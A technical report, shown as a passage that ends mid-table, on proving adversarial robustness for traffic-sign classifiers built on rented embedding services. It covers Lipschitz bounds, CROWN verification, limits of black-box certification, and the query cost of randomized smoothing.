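# Certified robustness for classifiers built on a remote feature extractor

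## The setting: a client's classifier on a provider's encoder

A robustness certificate for a classifier is a proof that no sufficiently small change to a given input can alter the label the classifier assigns to it. Most certification methods assume that the user can inspect the whole classifier. Many classifiers no longer fit that assumption, because a company rents the encoder, the largest part of the network, from a provider that runs it on its own servers, and trains only a small final part itself. The company then needs a proof about a function whose most complicated component it cannot inspect.

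An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a fixed-length vector called an embedding, so that similar inputs have nearby embeddings. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) call the commercial arrangement "encoder as a service". The provider trains a general-purpose encoder and charges customers to query it for embeddings, which they use to build their own classifiers. In the older kind of machine-learning service, the provider runs the entire classifier and returns a label. Liu and colleagues write that providers may keep their encoders confidential because training them takes a great deal of data and computation and because a public release could help people misuse them.

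### From photograph to label

A client might be a mapping company that receives photographs of traffic signs from drivers' phones and sorts them into ten types of sign. The company scales each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input x is a list of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1. It sends x to the provider, whose encoder f returns the embedding f(x), here a list of 1,024 numbers. The company passes the embedding to its own classifier g, the head, which computes a score for each type of sign and returns the type with the highest score, so the label is g(f(x)).

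The head in this example is linear, with 1,024 weights and one offset for each of the ten types, or 10,250 numbers in all. The company knows all of them because it trained the head itself, on the embeddings of 5,000 photographs that its staff had labelled. It knows only what the provider publishes about f. Any processing the provider's software does to a picture before the network runs, such as resizing it again, counts as part of f.

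Several services on sale in 2026 would suit the company, including Amazon's Nova Multimodal Embeddings. AWS's *Complete embeddings request and response schema* lists four vector lengths, from 256 to 3,072 numbers, and a setting that optimises the embedding for classification. It also lists a setting for lower or higher image resolution, but gives no figure for either. The response to an image request contains only the vector and a tag for the type of content. For the purposes of a proof, each combination of settings is a different f, so the company has to fix its settings before it trains the head and keep them unchanged afterwards.

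Google made Gemini Embedding 2 generally available on 22 April 2026. The model accepts images, text, documents, audio and video and, according to Google's *Gemini Embedding 2*, outputs only embeddings, each with up to 3,072 numbers. Cohere's *Embed 5* introduced two tiers, Pro and Fast, on 30 September 2026. Their vectors have 2,048 numbers by default. The sample response in Cohere's *Unlocking the Power of Multimodal Embeddings* contains the vector, a billing count and details of the submitted file, such as its format and bit depth.

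The providers disclose little about their networks. Cohere gives approximate parameter counts, 2.4 billion for Pro and 1 billion for Fast. AWS's service card for Amazon's model, *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings*, describes it only in outline, as a proprietary transformer (the standard architecture of current AI models) with an optional layer that shortens the vector. According to the card, the service supplies no confidence score for its embeddings. A more serious gap for certification is that none of the providers' responses includes a figure for how far the embedding would move if the picture changed slightly.

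### Perturbations, certificates and radii

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input, chosen so that the label g(f(x + δ)) differs from g(f(x)). Unless stated otherwise, this report measures its size by the usual ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual numbers. For the mapping company's pictures, an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 allows a single colour value to change by half its full range. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each moves by about a third of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, which nobody would see. The attacker may choose either of these changes or any of the many patterns in between.

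Defences that rest on experiments alone have a poor record. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, point out, stronger or better adapted attacks have got round many of them. A certificate avoids the contest because it covers every perturbation up to a stated size, whether or not anyone has yet found a way to search for it. Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, a paper about this very arrangement of client and provider, give the standard definition. Let h be the rule that issues the final label. A certificate with input radius R for the input x establishes that

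h(x + δ) = h(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R.

In the simplest case, h is the head applied to the embedding. In other methods, h is a majority vote over many noisy copies of the picture, and the certificate holds for the vote, not for the single prediction underneath it. The radius R differs from one picture to the next. Some methods prove R with certainty, while others use random sampling and prove it with a stated confidence, leaving a small probability, set by the client, that the radius is wrong.

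Certification methods are sound but usually not complete. Soundness means that when a method certifies a picture at a given radius, the label is constant within that radius. Incompleteness means that a failure to certify doesn't show that the picture is fragile, since the method may be too weak to find a proof.

A certified label can be wrong. If the head classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, it may give the same wrong label to every image in a wide neighbourhood, and the certificate will then be valid and have a large radius. The proof also covers only changes up to R, which is measured in pixel values. Turning the camera by a few degrees barely changes the scene, but it can change so many pixel values that the new image lies far outside any radius a method is likely to certify.

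Because correctness and stability can come apart, researchers report figures that combine them. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the input radius is at least r. The average certified radius, or ACR, is the mean input radius over the test inputs. Suppose the mapping company tests five photographs:

| Photograph | Label | Input radius | Contribution to ACR |
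|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | correct | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | correct | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | correct | 0 (no proof found) | 0 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.7 | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy is four out of five, or 80%. Certified accuracy at 0.1 is 60%, because photograph 4 no longer counts. At 0.25 it is 40%, at 0.6 it is 20%, and at 1.0 it is zero. Each certified figure is a guaranteed minimum, so if an attacker alters all five photographs by less than 0.25, at least two will still get the correct label.

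The ACR is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.32. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Certified accuracy is 60% from 0 to 0.2, 40% from 0.2 to 0.5 and 20% from 0.5 to 0.9, so the area is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.08. The two are equal only because photograph 5, which has the wrong label, counts as zero. Counting its full radius of 0.7 would raise the mean to 0.46, so two ACR figures are comparable only if both follow the same convention. The average also doesn't show how the radii are spread. One photograph with a radius of 1.6 and four with a radius of zero would also give 0.32, but a client that needs protection at 0.25 would have it for one photograph instead of two.

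### How far the encoder can stretch a change

The client can study its head as closely as it likes, but the attacker changes the picture, and the encoder stands between the two. What the client lacks is a limit on how much the encoder can magnify a change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The function that multiplies a number by three has a Lipschitz constant of 3, since inputs 0.1 apart come out 0.3 apart. For an encoder with Lipschitz constant L,

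‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

Suppose the company finds that its head keeps the same label for a photograph as long as the embedding moves by less than 0.6. This distance is the feature radius, R_F. If L is 3, no change to the picture smaller than 0.6 / 3 = 0.2 can move the embedding that far, so the photograph has an input radius of 0.2. The company can divide by any upper bound on L, though a loose bound makes the radius smaller than necessary. If it divides by a value below L, the proof is invalid.

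### What the attacker knows, and what the client receives

The attacker in this setting may know more than the client does. Zargarbashi and colleagues state the usual assumption that the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters as well as the clean input, and is limited only in the size of the perturbation. The provider hides the encoder's weights from its clients, but this gives little protection because an attacker can train an imitation. Liu and colleagues spent $16 to imitate an encoder that Clarifai sold as a service, and $931.60 to train and test four classifiers through the same service. They also copied CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, in under 54 hours on a single graphics processor, and classifiers built on the copy reached at least 93% of the accuracy of classifiers built on the original. An attacker can use such a copy to search for perturbations and then try them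 on the real service.

A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows, because it covers every perturbation within the radius. The one exception is for methods that add random noise, which require the noise to be fresh for each query and unknown to the attacker when they choose the perturbation.

The attacker also acts before the client sees anything. A driver who wants a false speed limit on the map uploads an altered picture, and the company has no clean original to compare it with, so it centres the certificate on the picture it receives. This is enough for ℓ2 distance, which is the same in both directions. If the attacker moved the clean picture by less than r, the clean picture lies within r of the altered one, so a certificate of radius r around the altered picture guarantees that both get the same label. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the region that the client must cover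 the inverse ball. For some kinds of attack, it differs from the region open to the attacker. If the attacker can insert words into a text, for example, the client must cover every text that it could get by deleting words from the one it received.

In this arrangement, an attacker can force a refusal more easily than an error. Suppose the company accepts a label only when the radius around the received picture is at least 0.25, and the label of a clean photograph stays constant out to 0.4. An attacker who moves the photograph by almost 0.25 towards the edge of that region may leave a margin of little more than 0.15, so the company rejects it. This keeps a genuine photograph off the map but does not put a false sign on it. To prevent forced refusals too, the clean photograph's label would have to stay constant out to 0.5, twice the attacker's limit, and the company would need a method strong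 enough to prove it.

The attacker cannot alter the head, the encoder or the 5,000 training photographs. Robustness to corrupted training data requires a different kind of certificate. The client also assumes that the provider applies the same f to every query, but cannot verify this from the returned vectors alone.

### Four levels of access

What a client can prove, and at what cost, depends on how much the provider discloses. Four levels cover the main cases.

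1. Embeddings only. The client may submit any picture it likes, including deliberately noisy ones, and sees the vector that comes back. The Amazon, Google and Cohere services work this way. Randomized smoothing, which replaces the classifier by its majority vote over noisy copies of the input, yields an input radius even here, though often at the price of thousands of queries per picture.

2. Embeddings plus a bound that the provider computes. Qu and colleagues propose a second service alongside the ordinary one. The client works out the feature radius from its head alone, sends it in together with the picture, and receives an input radius in return. The provider uses the weights to do the calculation but does not reveal them. Each test picture costs two queries, one to each service.

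3. A published Lipschitz constant. The provider releases one number, the constant itself or an upper bound on it, and the client divides every feature radius by that number with no further queries. Qu and colleagues derive a bound of this type from the encoder's parameters. They use it during training, as a penalty that discourages the encoder from magnifying small changes, but a provider could equally well publish it.

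4. Full weights. The client downloads the encoder and can run any certification method on it, including white-box certification, which computes with the weights directly, for example by passing bounds through the network layer by layer.

The levels are ordered by how much is disclosed, not by the size of the radii they yield. A Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair of images, including images that look nothing like traffic signs. A bound that the provider computes for one image can reflect how the encoder behaves near that image, so it may be much tighter.

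Access to an encoder's full weights does not guarantee that a client can verify robustness exactly. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that exact verification typically works only for smaller models of known architecture. Mistral, the French AI company, released an image, video and text encoder under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence on 30 November 2026. It has 1.24 billion parameters, 409 million of them in the part that processes images. A client with the weights of a modern open encoder may therefore end up using randomized smoothing, as clients without the weights do, though it can run the queries on its own machines.

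The leading multimodal embedding models fall at the two ends of this scale. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) divides them into those that companies such as Google, Amazon and ByteDance offer only through proprietary services and those that Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA release as open weights. Besides its closed Gemini model, Google has an open one, which Dua and Vera (2026) presented in *EmbeddingGemma 2* in October. The Amazon, Google and Cohere documentation neither gives a Lipschitz constant nor describes a service that computes radii. If the mapping company uses one of these three embedding services, it has to build its certificate from embeddings alone.

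## Why white-box certification is lost, and what queries alone can prove

A client with the encoder's weights could compute an input radius without sending the provider any noisy copies. The usual technique is bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer, computing limits on each neuron's value that hold for the whole ball of possible perturbations. CROWN, a 2018 method that underlies the leading verifier of 2026, uses straight lines as limits. A network with two neurons is enough to show how CROWN works and where it needs the weights.

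### Bound propagation on two neurons

Take a picture with only two pixel values, x₁ and x₂. Each neuron of the encoder forms a weighted sum of them:

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂.

It then applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The results, a₁ and a₂, are the embedding. The client's head scores the label "stop" as a₁ and "speed limit" as 1.5a₂. For the picture x = (0.6, 0.8), the sums are 1 and 0, so the embedding is (1, 0). The scores are therefore 1 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit", and the classifier predicts "stop".

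Suppose the client wants to know whether the label survives every perturbation shorter than r = 0.4.

1. **Range of each sum.** Each neuron's pair of weights has length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A perturbation of length 0.4 can therefore move each sum by at most 0.4. So z₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and z₂ between −0.4 and 0.4.

2. **Lines for each neuron.** The first sum is always positive, so a₁ = z₁ exactly. The second can have either sign, and the ReLU bends at zero. Over this range its graph lies on or below the line that joins its two end points, so a₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.2. It also lies on or above zero.

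3. **Range of each score.** The "stop" score is at least 0.6. The "speed limit" score is at most 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

The two limits meet at exactly 0.4. As Qu and colleagues describe CROWN, the certified radius is the largest r for which the lower bound on the winning score stays above the upper bounds on all the others, which here gives 0.4. But that comparison lets the attacker use one perturbation to lower the first score and a different one to raise the second. Subtracting the scores before looking for the worst case removes this freedom. With the line from step 2, the lead of "stop" is at least

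z₁ − 1.5(0.5z₂ + 0.2) = 1.25x₂ − 0.3.

At the original picture the lead is 0.7, and a perturbation of length 0.4 can lower it by at most 1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, so at least 0.2 remains. For a perturbation of any length r below 1, the same steps give a lead of at least 1 − 2r, so the label is constant for perturbations shorter than 0.5.

The true distance to the nearest picture with the other label is about 0.555. The method certifies a smaller distance because the straight line in step 2 overstates a₂ in the middle of its range. A complete verifier closes the gap by splitting the problem at the bend. If z₂ is negative, a₂ is zero and "stop" is safe out to 1. If z₂ is positive, a₂ = z₂ and the lead is at least 1 − 1.803r, which gives 0.555. This strategy, called branch and bound, may have to double the number of cases for every neuron whose sign is uncertain. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no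 known algorithm is fast on every network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

The client of an embedding service can't complete step 1. It knows its head's weights, 1 and 1.5, and the embedding it received, (1, 0), but the ranges of the sums depend on the encoder's weights, which it doesn't have. A different encoder, with z₁ = 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 9 and z₂ = 8x₁ − 6x₂, returns the same embedding for this picture, but its sums change ten times as fast, and the label changes at a distance of 0.055.

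### Why more queries do not settle it

One more query would tell these two encoders apart, but no finite number is enough in general if the encoder could be any function.

Suppose the client has sent any number of pictures, all with reassuring results, and is about to certify x at radius R. Choose a picture p inside the ball that the client has not sent, and a distance ε so small that no picture it has sent lies within ε of p. Let e be an embedding to which the head gives a different label. Now define a second encoder:

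f′(x′) = f(x′) + max(0, 1 − ‖x′ − p‖₂ / ε) · (e − f(p)).

The encoder f′ equals f except in a tiny region around p that contains none of the client's queries. At p, f′ returns the embedding e, which changes the label. The client would receive the same embeddings from either encoder, so it would choose the same queries, even if each depended on earlier answers, and reach the same verdict. A certificate would be false for f′, so a sound method cannot issue one for f either. This holds even if the encoder must be continuous, because f′ is continuous whenever f is.

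Choosing queries at random does not solve the client's problem. If the ball is divided into a million regions and the client sends 1,000 pictures, some region has at most a one in a thousand chance of receiving any of them, however the client chooses them. If the altered patch lies in that region, a method that certifies f 95% of the time will wrongly certify f′ at least 94.9% of the time.

A digital photograph has finitely many neighbours, so the client could in principle try them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), which is about language models, states that in the worst case a sound black-box verifier needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. The mapping company's pictures have far too many neighbours for that. Within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, an attacker can shift any 16,256 of the 150,528 colour values by one brightness step each. Even with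 one fixed set of 16,256 values, choosing which of them to shift gives more than 10^4,893 pictures.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies this problem formally for a user who queries a classifier supplied by an untrusted third party. One query shows whether the classifier gets a labelled example right, but finding out whether a perturbation can change the answer may take many more. The number depends on what the user already knows about the classifier. If it is a threshold on a single number, two queries at the ends of the permitted range are enough. If it may instead pick out an interval, any finite set of queries can miss a narrow interval between the queried points. The paper proves that some simple families of classifiers need an unbounded number of queries, and that some remain impossible to certify even under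 a more tolerant definition. It also gives a sufficient condition for certification, the existence of "witness sets", which are roughly finite sets of points whose labels determine whether a perturbation can change the answer.

### Sampled slopes are estimates

Measuring the missing Lipschitz constant through queries gives the client only a lower bound, and a certificate needs an upper bound. The client can send many pairs of neighbouring images, divide the distance between each pair's embeddings by the distance between the images, and take the largest ratio. The true constant may still be larger than this ratio.

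The best-known method of this type is CLEVER, proposed by Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues in 2018. It computes the gradient, the direction and steepness of the fastest change, at random points around the input, then uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest slope nearby. Dividing the winning class's lead by this slope gives a score in the same units as a radius. CLEVER would do very well on the two-neuron network, where the slope of the lead is 1 in half of the ball and 1.803 in the other half. A few samples would find the larger value, and 1 / 1.803 gives the true distance of 0.555.

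Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and constructed a case where the estimate fails. A function rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels before passing it to a fragile network. The network behaves almost as before, but its output is now flat everywhere except at the jumps between levels. Random samples almost surely land on the flat parts, where the slope is zero, so CLEVER rates the network as very robust. CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which this one lacks, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with steep ramps. The function then meets the requirement, and the narrower the ramps, the less likely the samples are to hit one. Rounding inside a computer can unintentionally have the same effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when it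 does.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw scores, before any function that could flatten them, and that its many random samples are likely to escape a small region with misleading gradients. It accepts that layers without a usable gradient, such as rounding, need separate treatment. This is a fair defence of CLEVER as a measurement, but it does not make the result a proof, because the samples are only likely to escape. Unlike CLEVER's intended user, the client of an embedding service receives no gradients. If the client uploads ordinary 8-bit image files, the format rounds the pixel values, so two pictures that differ by less than a brightness step can become the same file, and the measured slope is then zero.

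### Three ways out

The argument with the second encoder relies on three assumptions: the client wants a certificate for the head's own label g(f(x)), the encoder could be any function, and the client learns about the encoder only through queries. If the client can drop any one of these assumptions, it has a way to a proof.

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that its label is a majority vote over noisy copies of the picture. If f′ differs from f only in a region around p, and a noisy copy lands there with probability one in a billion, replacing f by f′ changes the vote shares by at most one part in a billion. An alteration that changes the vote substantially must affect enough of the noisy copies to show up in a sample of reasonable size. Vote shares also change slowly as the picture changes, whatever the encoder is, so a sample of votes at one picture can certify a radius around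 it.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also prove a weaker claim. Their certificates take less computation and limit how often, on average over future pictures, the method approves a label that a perturbation has flipped, but they guarantee nothing about any particular picture. They still rely on smoothing to get from clean to perturbed pictures, so this is a variant of the same workaround.

The second possibility is a Lipschitz bound L on the encoder, which limits how fast its features can change as the picture changes. The label then cannot change within a distance R_F / L of the picture, so a single query gives a certified radius. Further queries add almost nothing, because covering a ball in d dimensions takes at least 2^d balls of half its radius, and here d is 150,528.

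The limit has to come from outside the query record, and it may be loose. A standard method multiplies the bounds of a deep network's layers, so ten layers that each at most double a distance give a factor of 1,024, even if no actual perturbation is stretched that much. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* also objects that forcing a transformer to have a small Lipschitz constant prevents the sharp contrasts in attention that some tasks need. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) says that certificates from Lipschitz bounds can be ten times faster to compute than those from smoothing, but that they work with fewer architectures and often give smaller radii.

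Finally, the provider can do the calculation, for example by running CROWN on its own encoder. This gives the client a proof if the provider computed the radius correctly and used the same encoder that serves the client's queries.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

A client might argue that it has lost little, since exact verifiers cannot handle a commercial encoder even with the weights. Cullen and colleagues support this view, describing bound propagation as infeasible for complex architectures and high-dimensional data because it takes too much time and memory.

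The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which research teams run their verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won in both years. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. These are its results on six of the benchmarks:

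| Network | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice, fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet images, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs, binarized | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ImageNet images, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
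| CIFAR-10 images, vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG16 has exactly as many input values as the mapping company's photographs, so neither a large input nor a large number of parameters rules out verification. The result is limited, though, because the 18 cases range from changes to a single pixel to changes to every pixel, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes per case. VGG16 is also an older convolutional design built from ReLUs and other simple operations. The traffic-sign networks had a different problem, since the winner found real counterexamples for 36 of the 45 cases and no tool proved any.

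Transformers are much harder to verify. The two in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind to make verification easier. They classify small CIFAR-10 pictures with about 60% accuracy. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most one brightness step, so a proof guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.004. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 cases unresolved. The failure rate over all pictures would be somewhat lower, because the benchmark leaves out those that a simple CROWN-like method can easily verify.

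Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases, and no other tool found a counterexample. This is weak confirmation because the benchmark also excludes images on which a standard attack succeeds, so it can rarely reveal a false proof. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

The networks grew little between 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same VGG16 network and transformers of the same size. But the teams became more willing to attempt them. Both benchmarks were in the secondary track in 2025 because fewer than half of the teams had voted to include them in the main track, and both moved there in 2026.

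Work outside the competition has extended to parts of larger transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. These bounds apply to individual layers and do not certify the model's final output. CROWN did better than plain intervals on small models but worse on GPT-2.

Mistral's open image encoder has 409 million parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the competition's transformers. The client is right that complete verification is out of reach for an encoder like that, with or without the weights. Even small convolutional networks trained to be certifiable can be too hard to verify completely. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, with 1,000 seconds per case, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 cases on such networks, including 14% of the cases for the hardest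 network.

The reply is less convincing for encoders that a provider designs with certification in mind. Zargarbashi and colleagues compare published results on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. A network verified through its weights reached a certified accuracy of 35.0% with one pass per image. Randomized smoothing reached 56.08% but used 2,000 passes. The networks differ, so the gap in accuracy can't be attributed to the method alone. Sampling inherently requires many more passes, however, and a client that pays per query would pay for them on every image.

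## Randomized smoothing through the API and what it costs

Randomized smoothing works with any embedding service because it needs only the embeddings. The client sends noisy copies of a picture to the encoder, runs its own classification head on each embedding, and counts the resulting labels. The drawback is the number of queries, because the client can estimate each label's share of the votes only by sampling.

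### The theorem and why it holds

Let ε be Gaussian noise, which the client draws separately for each colour value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier h gives a picture x the label that g(f(x + ε)) takes with the highest probability. Call that probability p_A, and call the runner-up's probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation shorter than

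R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the label that h issues. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Since p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A, the client can work with p_A alone and use R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is positive whenever the winner takes more than half of the votes. With σ = 0.5 and a share of 90%, R is 0.64.

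Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the worst case. Suppose an attacker moves the picture by δ, so that the cloud of noisy copies is now centred at x + δ. The winning label had a share of at least p_A in the old cloud, and its share in the new one is smallest if its votes come from points that were likely in the old cloud and are unlikely in the new one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two likelihoods depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the winning label on the side away from the attacker's move.

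That leaves a problem in one dimension. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original picture, and after a move of length ‖δ‖₂ the winner's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ).

In the example, a share of 90% falls to 78% after a move of 0.25, to 61% after 0.5 and to 50% at 0.64, where the guarantee ends. Every other classifier with the same starting share keeps at least as many votes after the same move. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of pixel values, because directions at right angles to δ have no effect on the result.

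The formula is tight, meaning that the vote shares alone can't certify a larger radius than R. For any perturbation longer than R, there is a classifier with a flat boundary that has exactly the same vote shares but whose majority label changes. For a linear classifier, R is the true distance to the boundary. The true distance may be larger for a neural network, but proving it would take information that a client of an embedding service doesn't have.

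At σ = 0.5, the noise added to one of the mapping company's photographs has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the perturbations it protects against have lengths below 2. The vote is useful only if the encoder and head can still recognise a traffic sign through that noise, so the choice of σ is a compromise between accuracy and certified radius. Cohen and colleagues trained whole networks on noisy pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, plain accuracy fell to 44%, but 12% of images were still correct and certified at radius 3.

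### The procedure as a client runs it

The client fixes σ, the number of noisy copies N, and an error probability α (usually 0.001) before it looks at any votes. It then does the following for each picture.

1. It makes a small number of noisy copies, say 100, sends them to the encoder and runs the head on the embeddings. The most frequent label becomes the candidate.
2. It makes N fresh noisy copies, sends those too, and counts the votes k for the candidate.
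3. It computes a lower bound on the candidate's true share from k and N. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the share at which k or more votes out of N would have a probability of exactly α.
4. If the bound is above one half, it puts the bound into σΦ⁻¹ and outputs the candidate with the resulting R. Otherwise it abstains.

The chance that this procedure outputs a label and radius that are wrong for h is at most α. This bound relies on the client using a separate first sample to pick its candidate label. If the client picked the candidate from the same votes it then counted, and two labels each had a true share of one half, either label could get ahead by luck and the chance of an error would be about 2α.

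The theorem holds for any base classifier f, even a random one, which removes several worries about using commercial services. Noise pushes many colour values below 0 or above 1, so the client has to clip and round them before saving the copy as an ordinary image file. These steps come after the noise, so they count as part of f and don't affect the guarantee, although the same rounding can ruin an attempt to measure the encoder's slope. The guarantee also holds despite small random differences between runs on the provider's servers, as long as these are independent from query to query and the process that produces them stays the same.

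The client has reason to keep the radii private. An attacker who can see them knows to search only for perturbations larger than the radius, and Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

### How the radius grows with the number of queries

If all N votes go to the candidate, the lower bound on its share is α^(1/N), so the radius is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). This is the largest radius that a given number of queries can produce. The table compares it with the radius for a picture on which 90% of the votes agree, for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

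| Noisy copies N | R if all votes agree | R if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.64 |

For the picture with the divided vote, 1,000 queries give most of the attainable radius, and the next 99,000 add 0.07. Extra queries mainly help pictures with nearly unanimous votes, and even there the gain is slow. Raising the best case from 1.91 to 2.00 would take about 218,000 queries. The ceiling in the middle column also explains why certified accuracy in published results declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops straight to zero at the point where even a unanimous vote is no longer enough.

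To certify a test set of 1,000 photographs at N = 100,000, with 100 more noisy copies of each to choose the candidate, the mapping company sends 100.1 million queries. Prices vary by provider, but at an assumed $0.10 per thousand images, this costs $10,010. At N = 1,000, it costs $110. Each noisy copy contains 150,528 one-byte values, and noise compresses poorly, so certifying one photograph at N = 100,000 also requires uploading about 15 gigabytes.

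The provider's machines also have to do the computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on one graphics card. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that certifying the usual 50,000 test images at that rate takes more than 1,500 hours.

Many companies can afford a one-off test, but not $10 to certify every photograph that arrives from a driver's phone. A client that wants only the smoothed label, without a radius, can use far fewer noisy copies. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies per picture, 4% with 1,000, and 1% with 10,000.

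The error probability of 0.001 applies to each picture separately. Over 1,000 pictures, the chance that at least one radius is wrong could be as high as 63%. If the company wants to be 99.9% sure that all 1,000 certificates are right, it can divide the 0.001 equally among the pictures and use α = 0.000001 for each. This reduces the radii only slightly. The best radius at N = 100,000 falls from 1.91 to 1.82, the same as with 50,000 queries at the old α. For the picture with 90% agreement, the radius stays at about 0.63. Certified accuracy also changed little with α in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

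### What a client gets from an encoder it cannot train

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks end to end on noisy images. A client can train only its head this way. Qu and colleagues measured how well that works, as a baseline for their own design with a second service. They trained an encoder on one image dataset without accounting for noise, then used it for classification on others. The head had two hidden layers of 256 neurons.

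On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average certified radius was 0.091 at N = 100, 0.132 at 1,000, 0.148 at 10,000 and 0.157 at 100,000. The radii for pictures of house numbers were larger, from 0.130 to 0.226, and followed a similar pattern. At N = 100,000, the server spent about 74 seconds on each test picture.

These figures come from a head that Qu and colleagues trained on embeddings of noisy pictures. They drew new noise in each of the 25 passes through the training data, so every training picture required 25 queries. Training a head on clean embeddings takes only one query per picture, but that head's ACR on CIFAR10 was 0.106, even with N = 100,000.

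The 25 queries per training photograph, which Qu and colleagues count among the drawbacks of the plain service, are few compared with the number needed for certification. The mapping company's 5,000 training photographs take 125,000 queries in total, only a quarter more than certifying a single photograph at N = 100,000. A head trained with noise also achieved a larger ACR with 1,000 votes per picture than a head trained without noise achieved with 100,000. A client with a limited number of queries should therefore use them for noisy training first.

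The encoder remains the main limitation. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) reports an average radius of 0.501 on CIFAR10 at N = 10,000, using one of the networks that Cohen and colleagues trained entirely on noisy images. That is more than three times the 0.148 that Qu and colleagues obtained. The architectures also differ, so the frozen encoder may not explain the whole gap. A client can try to narrow the gap by running each noisy copy through a denoiser before sending it.

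### Sending fewer copies

The simplest saving is to lower N and accept the smaller radius. The certificate is just as trustworthy, since the Clopper–Pearson bound allows for the size of the sample. Seferis and colleagues worked out how much radius this costs on average. If most pictures have vote shares above 0.8, the fraction that survives is roughly

1 − 1.64 · z / √N,

where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. The noise level cancels out. The table shows the share of the average radius at N = 10,000 that remains with fewer copies. The two columns from Seferis and colleagues are for σ = 0.5.

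| N | Formula | Seferis and colleagues, CIFAR10 | Seferis and colleagues, ImageNet | Qu and colleagues, CIFAR10 with a frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
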